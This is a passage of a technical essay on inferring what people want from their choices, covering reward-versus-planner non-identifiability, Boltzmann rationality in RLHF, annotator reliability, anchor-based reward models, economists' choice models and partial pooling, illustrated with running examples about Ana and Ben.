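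This works only if her reward function cannot depend on whether the bank is sound. If "the bonus has arrived and the bank is sound" counts as a separate state, the reward function can favour saving in that state and spending in others, and the greedy explanation fits again. Requiring wants to stay fixed therefore means assuming something about what they can depend on.

The sign-flipped pair still fits under that assumption, and so do planners that treat the reward as a code. For example, let 1 stand for saving and 2 for spending. The planner reads the first decimal digit of a person's reward for spending when the bank is sound, and the second when it is failing. Ana saves when the bank is sound and spends when it is failing, so her reward is 0.12. Ben spends in both cases, so his is 0.22. One planner with fixed rewards then fits both people in both environments, but we can't learn what they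 want from those rewards. A reward can have as many decimal digits as necessary, so the code can cover any number of environments. The planner can also be short, because it only has to read the code.

More generally, let φ be any one-to-one rule that turns each reward function into another, and write p(w, R) for the policy that a person with reward R follows in environment w. Define a new planner that undoes φ before it plans:

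p′(w, R) = p(w, φ⁻¹(R))

If everyone's reward is really R, then p′ with the reward φ(R) predicts the same behaviour in every environment. For example, φ could flip the sign of the reward or swap the rewards for saving and spending. A preference for short programs can exclude complicated versions of φ, but not these simple ones.

Data from more environments does help once the planner is restricted. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that if people choose by the Boltzmann rule and look ahead in a known way, observing them in two sufficiently different environments reveals their rewards up to a constant.

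Even a restriction on the planner's form alone can be informative. Suppose Ben says a year ahead that he will save his bonus, then spends it when it arrives. Assume only that he discounts hyperbolically, that his choices contain no noise, and that saving is worth 18 to him. If spending is worth S, his two answers imply

18/(1 + k) < S < 18(1 + k)/(1 + 2k)

S lies between 14.4 and 15 if k is 0.25, and between 9 and 12 if k is 1. The assistant cannot tell which k is right, but S is below 18 for every positive k. The assistant can therefore conclude from the shared form, without knowing Ben's parameters, that he values what he would get from saving more than what he gets from spending, and that only the delay puts him off.

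### Giving each person a planner

If Ana and Ben have separate planners, the theorem applies to each of them. An assistant can therefore assign them any two reward functions. It can attribute the difference in their behaviour entirely to wants, by assigning them the same planner, or entirely to bias, by assigning them the same reward function.

If a designer assumes that everyone shares one planner, differences in people's behavior can't be explained by differences in their biases. If the designer instead gives everyone the same reward function and lets only their planners vary, those differences can't be explained by what people want, so the Ben who misses his family must be making a mistake.

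People still judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. But they also cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and another in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles. Some participants changed their minds after hearing an argument. People could therefore share a planner and disagree about which parts of it are mistakes.

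Evidence about how a person reaches a decision may reveal what they want when their behaviour does not. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet from Bob. She may want to win the money and think her cards are better than his. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confident manner that he has the better hand. These goals are exact opposites in this hand, but either would explain her call. If someone could see that she was calculating the odds from the cards, they would have good reason to think she wanted the money. That requires knowing what the steps in her brain's processing mean, which is hard to establish.

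### An attempt to learn the planner

In 2019, Shah and colleagues tested how much a system could learn with very weak assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, each with its own reward, which is mathematically like assuming that many people share one planner. They pointed out that the sign-flipped explanation still fits the behavior, so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the system knows the person's reward in some of the tasks.

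Shah and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated agents in small mazes with seven rewarded or penalised squares. One agent was optimal, and the others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or prone to temptation in either the naive or the sophisticated way. Each also had a noisy version, making twelve in all. The system used 8,000 demonstrations to try to infer what an agent wanted. They then worked out the best plan for the inferred reward and measured how much of the maximum true reward that plan earned.

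Most of the methods used a neural network as the planner. In some versions the network learned to imitate the agent, while in others it imitated a standard optimal or Boltzmann-rational agent.

| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Neural planner, assumes an optimal agent | 67.0% |
| Neural planner, assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent | 79.7% |
| Neural planner learned with some known rewards | 89.5% |
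| Neural planner learned from a near-optimal starting point | 86.4% |
| Neural planner learned without either assumption | 2.6% |
| Exact planner, assumes an optimal agent | 71.9% |

The 2.6 per cent result illustrates the theorem. On new mazes, this method correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of the optimal agent's moves, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version that started near optimal, but the reward it inferred was almost useless.

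Shah and colleagues were fairly pessimistic about learning the planner. Learning improved the average by 7 to 10 percentage points over assuming a Boltzmann-rational agent. When the agent was optimal, however, the exact planner achieved 98.1 per cent of the maximum reward, while the learned neural planners achieved only 86 to 89 per cent. The loss from using an approximate planner was therefore somewhat larger than the gain from learning. But on the noisy Boltzmann agent, the exact planner achieved only 8.7 per cent because it did not allow for noise, while the learned planners achieved around 90 per cent.

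These results are old, and better neural planners might reduce the loss. The experiment also used no human data. The system learned a separate planner for each agent, so the experiment did not test whether one learned planner could work for agents with different biases.

Several later methods, such as Kim and colleagues' model of foresight and Banerjee and colleagues' model of attention, specify the planner's form in advance and let only a few parts vary. Others share the reward function and let the planner differ. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes methods that give all demonstrators one reward function and estimate how noisy or expert each of them is. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses one reward function but different rationality parameters for demonstrations before and after someone directs the demonstrator's attention to a neglected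 feature of the task.

A shared reward is sensible when several people show a robot how to carry a cup without spilling it, but much less so for Ana and Ben's bonuses, since people use money for many different things.

### Two conflicting wants in one person

Even a correct description of a bias can leave it unclear what a person wants. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, models a dieter with two decision systems. The fast, automatic one gives a donut a reward of 1 and a kale smoothie 0. The slower, more deliberate one gives the donut −1 and the smoothie 1. Resisting the donut costs the dieter effort in proportion to the reward that the fast system gives up:

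value of the donut = −1

value of the smoothie = 1 − ψ

With a ψ of 3, the smoothie is worth −2, so the dieter eats the donut. Now suppose the dieter chooses today what to eat tomorrow, and the fast system multiplies tomorrow's rewards by 0.5 while the slow system multiplies them by 0.9. The donut is then worth −0.9 and the smoothie 0.9 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.6, so the dieter commits to the smoothie.

Peysakhovich shows that inverse reinforcement learning with an ordinary rational planner can misread a person whose choices come from both a fast and a slow system, and can recommend changes that make them worse off. The alternative method recovers the person's goals correctly only if the slow system's reward is what they truly want. Most dieters would probably accept that assumption, but someone who thinks the pleasure of a donut counts for something would not.

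### How economists infer preferences

Economists have dealt with similar problems for decades in *dynamic discrete choice* models, which infer preferences from sequences of choices. These models usually assume that everyone plans optimally and that the apparent noise comes from what the observer cannot see. According to Rawat and Rust, behaviour then reveals only differences in value:

log(P(a)/P(b)) = V(a) − V(b)

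Suppose someone receives a bonus every year and spends it 88 per cent of the time. The natural log of 0.88/0.12 is about 2, so spending is worth 2 more than saving to this person, but this difference does not determine the reward for either. The equation also fixes the amount of noise, which an observer cannot easily separate from the strength of a preference.

The economist needs three more assumptions. The first is the reward from one action, called the *anchor*. If the anchor is spending and its reward is 10, then saving must have a value of 8. The second is the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it arrives a year later. If the factor is 0.8, the reward from saving is 8/0.8 = 10, but if it is 0.5, the reward is 16. The third is what the person believes. If the person thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that the bank will pay, a discount factor of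 0.8 implies a reward of 8/(0.8 × 0.5) = 20. Economists often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities.

The calculation is similar with many states and actions. The anchor determines one value in each state, the observed choice probabilities determine the others, and the equation that links each value to future values gives the rewards. Without the assumptions, there are far too many unknowns. In a problem with 10 states and two actions, behaviour supplies 10 numbers, while the discount factor, rewards and beliefs amount to about 200 unknowns.

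If the anchor is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong too, even though the model fits the data perfectly. Rawat and Rust illustrate this with a reward equal to the log of the probability that the person takes each action. Optimal behaviour under this reward matches the observed behaviour exactly. This is a noisy version of the greedy pair, and it fails the same way when the environment changes. Someone with this reward would save just as often at a collapsing bank as at a sound one, because the future adds nothing to the value of saving or not saving.

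Some anchors are more believable than others. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading fiction in instalments, which assumed that a reader who gives up the story gets zero reward from then on. They also describe a study of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game. Taking that reward as known, the researchers used the players' serves to infer part of the planner, namely what the players believed about their chances. Shah and colleagues similarly use tasks with known rewards. This approach works best where nearly everyone has the same goal.

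Differences between people's planners can even be useful if the people share a reward. Rawat and Rust cite a result that observing experts who plan different distances ahead can reveal both their rewards and their discount factors. They also point out that a model can sometimes predict the effect of a change correctly even when the data don't fully determine the rewards.

### Hidden types of people

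The methods above can allow for differences the economist can observe, such as age. For hidden differences, economists often use a finite mixture model like the one Bruhin and colleagues fitted to choices between gambles. The question is then how many times the economist must observe each person to discover the types.

Suppose that half of all people save their bonus 90 per cent of the time and the other half save it 10 per cent of the time. If we observe each person once, we can't distinguish this population from one in which everyone saves half the time. Two observations per person show that people differ, since 41 per cent save twice, rather than the 25 per cent we would see if everyone saved half the time. But we would get the same results if 40 per cent of people saved about 99 per cent of the time and the others about 17 per cent. A third observation distinguishes these two populations,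 because 36.5 per cent of people save all three times in the first and about 39 per cent do in the second.

Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, prove a much more general result. Three periods are enough in a simple case if people's observed circumstances take at least as many values as there are types and changes in circumstances affect the types' choices differently enough. If a person's last choice can influence the next one, around six periods are enough under further conditions. These results assume unlimited numbers of people, so they do not show how large a real sample must be.

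Such methods find each type's policy, or how it behaves. They don't determine whether the types differ in their wants or in their planners, and the theorem applies to each type just as it does to each person. Economists often settle this question by assumption. *Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models* (2025), which builds on Kasahara and Shimotsu's result, lets a person's rewards depend on their type. It also assumes that the type is permanent, which is more plausible for repeated choices of one kind than across different tasks, given how much people's learning rates changed between Eckstein and colleagues' games.

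### Well-informed people as a benchmark

Another approach uses evidence about the planner beyond the choices themselves. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019), in *Regressive Sin Taxes, With an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax*, combined records of household purchases with a survey of people's nutrition knowledge and self-control. They used people who know a lot about nutrition and have good self-control as a benchmark for what otherwise similar people would choose without their biases.

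For example, suppose Ben drinks 10 litres of soda a month, while people with similar tastes and incomes but more knowledge and self-control drink 6. The method attributes the 4-litre difference to bias. If we instead used a universal planner that assumed everyone was fully informed, we would infer that Ben likes soda more than the others do.

Whether people's choices reflect their tastes or their mistakes affects how much a tax can help them. According to *Sin Taxes*, an article from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, people with lower incomes drink more sugary drinks, know less about nutrition and report less self-control over these drinks. A tax would take their money even if they drank more purely because of taste, but if part of their extra consumption is a mistake, it would also bring them closer to the amount they would choose with better information and more self-control.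 Allcott and colleagues' model, which accounts for these biases, gives an optimal federal tax of 1 to 2.1 cents per ounce.

The method's main weakness is that people may differ in other ways. Some may have learned about nutrition because they already cared about their health. Part of the 4 litres would then come from a difference in wants, and the method would overstate Ben's bias. Researchers can compare people who report similar tastes, but they cannot adjust for tastes that nobody measured. People who say they lack self-control may also mean different things by it.

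### What each method assumes people have in common

Each of these methods gets around the theorem by holding something fixed:

| Method | What people have in common | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dynamic discrete choice | Optimal planning, a known discount factor, accurate beliefs and the reward for the anchor action | Other rewards, according to observed characteristics |
| Hidden types, as economists often use them | The same planner, and a permanent type for each person | Rewards, according to type |
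| Methods that estimate expertise | The reward | Noise or expertise |
| Well-informed benchmark | Wants, among people with similar measured tastes and circumstances | Knowledge and self-control |

Shah and colleagues' approach is missing from the table because it compares one agent's tasks and does not need any two agents to be alike.

The methods can easily lead to different conclusions about Ben. A model that gives him Ana's k will attribute his spending to what he wants. A model with hidden types may place him in a group of habitual spenders and attribute the group's behaviour to whatever the model allows to vary. The benchmark method will compare him with well-informed colleagues of the same age and income. If they save, it will count his spending as a mistake, unless the survey also recorded whether his family lives abroad.

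## Telling how rational a person is from how much they care

The theorem that any want fits any behaviour allows every conceivable planner. Assuming that everyone follows the Boltzmann rule excludes most of these planners, but it leaves an ambiguity that matters whenever an assistant has to weigh one person's wants against another's. Under this rule, the probability that a person picks A over B is

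P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

where Δ is how much more reward the person gets from A than from B. The probability depends only on the product βΔ. Someone who picks A very reliably may care a lot about the difference, or may just choose carefully, and watching them choose between A and B more often cannot show which.

### The same choices with two different winners

Suppose an assistant books the restaurant for Ana and Ben's weekly lunch together. It has often seen each of them choose between restaurants A and B when eating alone. Ana picks A 88 per cent of the time, so her βΔ is log(0.88/0.12), or about 2. Ben picks B 73 per cent of the time, so his βΔ in favour of B is about 1. The assistant's goal is to book the restaurant with the higher total reward.

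| Assumption | Ana's β | Ana's gain from A | Ben's β | Ben's gain from B | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal β | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | A, by 1 |
| Ben is less careful | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 4 | B, by 2 |

Both rows predict the same choices. Ben's β might be 0.25 because he usually picks a restaurant in a hurry, with two small children. If Ana's β is 1, the answer changes from A to B once Ben's β falls below 0.5.

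If the assistant served only Ben, the ambiguity would be harmless as long as his β stayed the same across choices, because multiplying all his rewards by four does not change which option is best for him. It matters when people with different wants have to share something, such as a restaurant or a chatbot.

Setting β to 1 for everyone implies that if Ana chooses more consistently than Ben, she has more to gain, even if the designer intends it only as a technical default. Economists call comparing one person's gains with another's an *interpersonal comparison of utility*. Rescaling everyone's rewards to run from 0 to 1 avoids the assumption about β but makes a different comparison. It treats everyone as having the same amount at stake, so a person who hardly minds where they eat counts as much as one with a severe allergy.

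Assuming that everyone has the same β does not look realistic. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, reanalysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who had to say which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the size of each difference was the same for every participant. The slope relating this difference to a person's choices, which corresponds to β, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. If we assumed equal β, we would infer that the most consistent participant cared six times as much about the same difference as the least consistent one. Differences in eyesight and attention are more natural explanations, though some participants may have cared more about being right. The range could be narrower or wider for choices about restaurants.

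### What choices can identify

The table below assumes unlimited data and the Boltzmann rule, with a positive β that stays the same across all of a person's choices.

| | β shared by everyone | β personal |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward shared** | Differences in reward, up to one common multiplier. Disagreement counts as noise. | Differences in reward, up to one common multiplier, and the ratio of one person's β to another's, if people's comparisons overlap enough. |
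| **Reward personal** | Each person's differences in reward, up to one multiplier common to all. Strength of preference is comparable between people, but only because of the assumption about β. | Each person's differences in reward, up to a separate multiplier for each person. Strength of preference is not comparable between people. |

Standard RLHF assumes that everyone shares the same reward and the same β. A won at lunch because the reward was personalised while β stayed at 1, even though that seems like a modest improvement on the standard assumption. If both are personal, the assistant can still learn that Ana prefers A and that Ben prefers B. It can also learn whether Ben's preference for B over A is stronger than his preference for B over a third restaurant, but not whether it is stronger than Ana's preference for A.

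### When people share a reward

Suppose instead that Ana and Ben have the same reward function, and that Ana picks A 88 per cent of the time and Ben 73 per cent. Δ is then the same for both, so Ana's β must be twice Ben's.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*. They allow β to be zero, for someone who answers at random, or negative, for someone who tends to pick the worse option. Their theorem requires a chain of comparisons linking every option to every other, and a chain of people linking every informative annotator to every other, where neighbours in the chain have both judged the same pair of unequally good options. On such a pair, the log-odds of the two people's choices are β₁Δ and β₂Δ, so dividing one by the other gives the ratio of their βs. The chains then extend these ratios to everyone.

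Fixing the largest β at 1 or −1 removes the common multiplier but leaves the sign undetermined. In the example, a Δ of 2 with βs of 1 and 0.5 fits the choices as well as a Δ of −2 with βs of −1 and −0.5. In the second case, B is the better restaurant and both people tend to pick the worse one. The choices alone cannot rule this out, so Hosseini and colleagues assume that reliable annotators outnumber those who reverse their answers. Their method starts with every reward at zero and equal trust in every annotator, so the first learning step works roughly like a majority vote.

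They tested this with four simulated annotators, running each mixture 200 times. The table shows how often the method found the right sign, compared with a version that started from large random rewards.

| Annotators | Starting from zero | Starting from large random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

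With ten annotators, the method found the right sign about 99 per cent of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones, and about half the time when the numbers were equal. In these simulations, each annotator judged pairs that no one else judged, a case the theorem does not cover. The annotators were linked only by a shared reward formula, so learning from one person's answers also changed the predictions for everyone else's.

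The method depends heavily on people sharing a reward. In the original lunch example, Ana picks A and Ben picks B. A model that gives them the same reward function has to represent one of them as reversing their answers. If most other people agree with Ana, it will give Ben a negative β and count each of his visits to B as evidence that A is better. That would be right if Ben were a saboteur with Ana's tastes, but an honest person with the opposite tastes would make the same choices. Sabotage is a real concern with paid annotators, but it usually isn't why someone disagrees with the majority about lunch.

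### Measuring preferences in money

We can compare Ana and Ben without assuming equal β by expressing both their preferences in a common currency. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) considers an electricity grid operator that pays households to shift their heating or laundry to other times. The operator wants the lowest total cost, and learns each household's costs from that household's choices between pairs of schedules.

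In their main analysis, Landolt and colleagues treat everyone's β as known and set it to 1. If that is wrong, the operator can burden the wrong household. Suppose moving the laundry costs Ana $2 and Ben $4, and their βs are 1 and 0.25 per dollar. Ben's choices look like those of someone with a β of 1 and a cost of $1, so the operator asks him to move his laundry, although his real cost is twice Ana's. Landolt and colleagues mention that equal βs could make sense if less rational people compensated by thinking longer, but accept that this may be difficult in practice.

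In an appendix, they propose estimating β by offering a household the same schedule twice with different payments. Its costs then cancel out, and the probability that it takes the higher payment is

1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference in payment))

If Ben takes an extra $4 only 73 per cent of the time, his β is 1/4 = 0.25 per dollar. The operator can then divide his apparent cost of $1 by 0.25 to get the true cost of $4. The possible error in the result is proportional to 1/β and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so the operator would need about sixteen times as many answers from Ben as from Ana for the same guarantee.

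The weakness of this test is that almost anyone will take more money for the same thing. Ben could have a very high β for that question and a low one for complicated schedules. It would probably be better to attach the payment to the choice that matters, which Landolt and colleagues' equations also allow. Suppose restaurant A offers Ben a discount of m dollars, and B is worth Δ dollars more to him at full price. Then

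P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Δ − m)))

Ben chooses A 50 per cent of the time when m = Δ, whatever his β is. So if he chooses A half the time at a discount of $4, his preference for B is worth $4 to him. A low β makes the 50 per cent point harder to locate but does not shift it.

Using money this way assumes that a dollar is worth the same to everyone. If Ben earns much less than Ana, $4 probably matters more to him, and counting their dollars equally understates his preference. Money also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Landolt and colleagues deal with this by paying each household according to how much its participation lowers the estimated costs of the others. They prove that, with high probability, the most a household can gain by misreporting its preferences shrinks as the household answers more questions.

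### Anchor questions

A designer can also ask whether each option is good enough to pass a fixed standard, instead of only asking which of two options is better. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use two such standards, called *anchors*, to separate how good an answer is from how much opinions of it vary. Their model gives each chatbot answer an average reward r and a spread s. The probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

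Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ turns its input into a probability using the normal distribution. Doubling every r and every s leaves this probability unchanged. The spread therefore causes the same problem as β, with a large spread acting like a low β.

The two anchors here are "acceptable", at 0 on the reward scale, and "good", at 1. An answer with reward r passes an anchor at τ with probability Φ((r − τ)/s), where s is the spread. If an answer is good in 50 per cent of judgements, r = 1. If it is also acceptable in 84 per cent, r is one spread above 0, so s = 1. If it were acceptable in only 69 per cent, r would still be 1 but s would be 2. Two anchors are enough because they provide two equations for the two unknowns, r and s.

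Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets in which annotators often disagreed. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on one of these datasets, MultiPref, the three versions with anchors chose the better answer 78 to 82 per cent of the time on RewardBench, a standard test. A standard reward model did so 72 per cent of the time, and a model with spreads but no anchors did so 73 per cent of the time. In a test with a smaller Llama model, removing half of the anchor labels reduced accuracy only slightly.

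Some of this improvement may come from the source of the anchor labels. Fang and colleagues took them from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges, so the labels gave the new model extra information about quality as well as a fixed scale. The gains were also uneven. After training on MultiPref, one of the versions with anchors scored 58.2 per cent on a second test, PPE-P, compared with 59.3 per cent for the standard model.

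These anchors put answers on a scale, but they don't make that scale comparable between people. To compare Ana with Ben, the assistant would have to ask each of them whether a restaurant is acceptable and whether it is good, and assume that both words mark the same levels of reward for both people. If Ben calls a meal good only when it is the best he has had all year, his two anchors are further apart in reward than Ana's, and the assistant will underestimate how much he cares. A similar problem arises when raters use a scale from 0 to 100 differently.

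### Predicting β from a person's traits

A third approach is to let β depend on facts about the annotator or the setting. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume one reward function for everyone and write β as a known term plus an unknown combination of such facts. A simple case is

β = 1 + γ × (years of relevant training)

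Suppose Ben has no training and Ana has two years, and that βΔ for the same pair of answers is 1 for Ben and 2 for Ana. Ben's β is 1 by assumption, so Δ is 1. Ana's β is then 2, so γ is 0.5. If the designer had set the known term to 2 instead of 1, Δ would be 0.5 and γ would be 1, and the model would fit equally well. Without a known term, the data could not determine the scale.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on simulated data that followed their assumptions. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true values about 95 per cent of the time, as they should. But even with 600 comparisons, the intervals were 1.26 wide on average, while none of the true values was above 0.5. Estimating β and the reward together can therefore require a lot of data even when the model is right.

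The assumption of a shared reward is again the main difficulty. Suppose that older annotators prefer formal answers and younger ones prefer casual answers, and that most annotators are young. The model cannot represent this as a difference in taste, so it will tend to give older annotators a low or negative β, as if age had made them worse at recognising a good answer. A trait is evidence about β only if it does not also affect what people want, and age, education and nationality probably affect both.

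### Differences that are hard to notice

All of these methods assume that a person's β stays the same from one comparison to the next, apart from any changes in setting that Liu and colleagues' formula captures. Xing argues that it often does not. An annotator may be split between two chatbot answers because they are about equally good, or because one contains a serious error that is hard to spot. Xing's model allows for this by giving each comparison its own β, which measures how much attention gets through to the relevant difference, and a default η, such as a habit of picking the longer answer:

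log(P(B) / P(A)) = η + βΔ

Here Δ is how much better B is for the person than A. Ben's choice of restaurant B 73 per cent of the time makes the left-hand side 1. That fits at least three explanations:

| Δ | β | η | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | B is slightly better for Ben, and he notices |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | B is much better for him, but he barely notices |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | A is better for him, but he tends to pick B because his app lists it first |

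Xing proves that comparisons alone cannot separate reward, attention and defaults. For any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the data exactly. If there are no defaults, the majority choice in each pair shows which option is better, but not by how much. Collecting more comparisons or using a larger reward model does not help.

Low attention also makes each answer less informative. Suppose that either A or B is better by 1 unit, there are no defaults, and we want to identify the better option with at most a 5 per cent chance of error. By Xing's formula, we need at least 4 answers if β is 1 and at least 325 if β is 0.1.

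Ignoring differences in attention can even reverse a ranking. Take three savings accounts worth 2, 1 and 0 to Ben. The best account's advantages are in the small print, while the middle one beats the worst on the headline interest rate. Ben picks the best account over either of the others 60 per cent of the time, and the middle over the worst 88 per cent of the time. In every pair, he chooses the better account more often than not. But a standard reward model with a single β ranks the middle account first, because it treats the 88 per cent result, which comes from an easy comparison, as evidence that the middle account is very valuable.

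These figures suggest that β varies. With a single β and no defaults, the log-odds for the first and third comparisons should add up to the log-odds for the second. Here they add up to 0.4 + 2 = 2.4, but the second is only 0.4. Xing looked for such mismatches in 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbot answers. The mismatches made up 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent in simulations where only chance produced them (p = 0.008).

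Single scores therefore do not fit these votes exactly, though the misfit is very small, at about 0.003 bits of information per vote. It also weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). Uneven attention could cause the misfit, but so could differences in what people want, since the votes come from many people asking different questions. The test would also miss some errors. If everyone has a constant bias towards long answers, single scores can fit the votes perfectly while measuring length as well as quality.

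### Response times

People's response times can supply some of the information that their choices lack. In the experiment with tilted bars, participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the two bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Xing calculated that a single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference, while the response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. That is still not much information from one trial, but an assistant could record response times with almost no effort.

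If Ben picks B 73 per cent of the time and decides quickly, a strong preference and a low β become more plausible than a near tie. But he might also be quick because he doesn't care about lunch, or slow because a child is talking to him. To compare him with Ana, the assistant would have to know how much each of them usually slows down on close decisions. It could learn this from choices where it already knows the difference in reward, but these are rare in ordinary life, though easy to construct with tilted bars. Xing also acknowledges that the experiment tested perception, so it does not show how well response times would work for preferences.

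### Changing β from one comparison to the next

If β varies between comparisons, a designer could try to estimate it for each one. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this with a language model as a judge. The judge estimates the probability D that the annotator's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and the method sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

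where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With a θ of 0.5 and a k of 10, for example, a choice with a D of 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and a choice with a D of 0.8 gets 0.05. Because D depends on the answer chosen and not just on the question, someone who avoids a common mistake keeps nearly full weight.

Horter and colleagues tested this on a dataset with about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. They simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four, trained a reward model on these preferences and used it to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter language model. The resulting model gave the unbiased answer 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 42.4 per cent before fine-tuning. With a fixed β, the figure was about 1.7 per cent, whether β was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. This is expected from the formula at the start of this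 section, because changing β for every comparison at once only rescales the rewards, so the answer that most annotators preferred still gets the highest reward.

The result depends on how accurately the judge detects each bias. Compared with a fixed β, results improved by over 80 percentage points for each of the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85 per cent accuracy, but by at most 1 point for the four on which it was close to guessing. The judge had also been corrected using 20 labelled examples of each bias, because it sometimes misidentified the biased answer. Human annotators' mistakes may be harder to recognise than simulated ones on questions designed to reveal a particular bias.

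This method does not help the assistant choose between Ana's restaurant and Ben's, because two people who make the same choice get the same β even if one of them usually chooses more carefully. It also lets a language model decide what counts as a mistake. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running psychological research has found that people choose less rationally. That defence is reasonable for errors in arithmetic but weaker for the Linda problem, where a judge that always marks the typical answer as biased would also discount the answers of people who had only read the question differently.

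## The data needed to fit a model per person or group

Even where choices can reveal a person's parameters, an assistant has to estimate them from the few choices it has seen. After three of Ben's purchases, it may do better to treat him like everyone else than to fit a model to those purchases alone. This is a trade-off between *bias*, the error from using a model that does not fit Ben, and *variance*, the error from fitting random variation in his data.

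### When a person's own data beat the average

Suppose the assistant must estimate the log of Ben's k. On a log scale, doubling and halving k are equally large changes. A universal model gives everyone the population average of log k, μ. Its squared error for each person is the squared difference between their log k and μ, and the average of these errors over everyone is the variance between people, τ².

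A personalised model uses only the person's own data. Suppose each observation equals their true log k plus random noise with variance σ². The average of n observations then has an expected squared error of σ²/n. This is smaller than τ² once n passes the break-even point:

n = σ²/τ²

Partial pooling takes a weighted average:

estimate = w × (the person's own average) + (1 − w) × μ

Its expected squared error is w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²τ², which is lowest when

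w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

The error is then (1 − w)τ². The table shows the results for τ² = 0.25 and σ² = 4, where the break-even point is 16 observations.

| Observations | Universal | Personalised | Weight w | Partially pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 4.000 | 0.06 | 0.235 |
| 10 | 0.250 | 0.400 | 0.38 | 0.154 |
| 16 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 100 | 0.250 | 0.040 | 0.86 | 0.034 |

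With 10 observations, a model fitted separately to each person does worse than using the average for everyone, and partial pooling does better than both. With 100, the separate and partially pooled models are almost equally good.

The weight w is also the reliability of the person's average. Bagaïni and colleagues put the reliability of behavioural risk tasks at 0.25, which makes the noise variance three times the variance between people. A designer would need to run the whole task three times per person to match the universal model. For self-descriptions, which have a reliability of 0.61, one answer is enough to match it.

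### People far from the average

Ana's k is 0.25 and Ben's is 1. If the population's average log k corresponds to a k of 0.5, each is about 1.4 standard deviations from it, in opposite directions. Even if ten observations of Ben average exactly his true value, partial pooling lowers the estimate of his k to 0.65. The assistant then estimates that saving is worth 18/1.65 = 10.9 to Ben, more than the 10 he gets from spending, and wrongly expects him to save. After 100 observations with the same average, the estimate would be 0.91 and the prediction would be right.

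After ten observations, partial pooling is still the best of the three methods for Ben, with an expected squared error of 0.24, compared with 0.40 from his own data alone and 0.48 from the universal model. But in a normally distributed population, the 6 per cent of people more than about 1.9 standard deviations from the average would do better with a model based only on their own data, and the 46 per cent closest to the average would do slightly better with the universal model. The assistant can't tell in advance who belongs to these groups.

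### What the formula assumes

The formula treats τ² as known, but a designer has to estimate it. This adds little error if there are enough people. In simulations reported in *PEBS*, estimating the spread from 100 people increased the error by about 4 per cent compared with knowing it exactly, and estimating it from 1,394 people increased it by about 0.2 per cent.

The values of k across the population should also be roughly normally distributed. If half of all people had Ana's k and half had Ben's, the average of 0.5 would describe nobody, and it would be better to work out which type a person belongs to than to pull their estimate towards the average. Each observation should also be equally noisy, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' answers range from firm preferences to responses with no preference behind them, depending on the task, the content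 and the person.

More observations reduce the error only if the parameter is identifiable. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) gives the example of a user who picks chatbot A's answer 60 per cent of the time. The user may be paying full attention, with A giving the better answer 60 per cent of the time. Or A's answer may always be better, with the user paying attention only 20 per cent of the time and guessing otherwise (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6). Collecting more of these answers would not distinguish the two explanations. Partial pooling would still produce an estimate of the user's attentiveness, but it would come from the designer's assumptions about users in general.

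### The rating scales of 1,394 people

*PEBS* applied partial pooling to real ratings from PRISM, a public dataset in which people from 75 countries scored chatbot answers. The analysis covers 1,394 raters, who gave between 6 and 144 ratings each. It models each rating as

rating = a × (score from a shared reward model) + b

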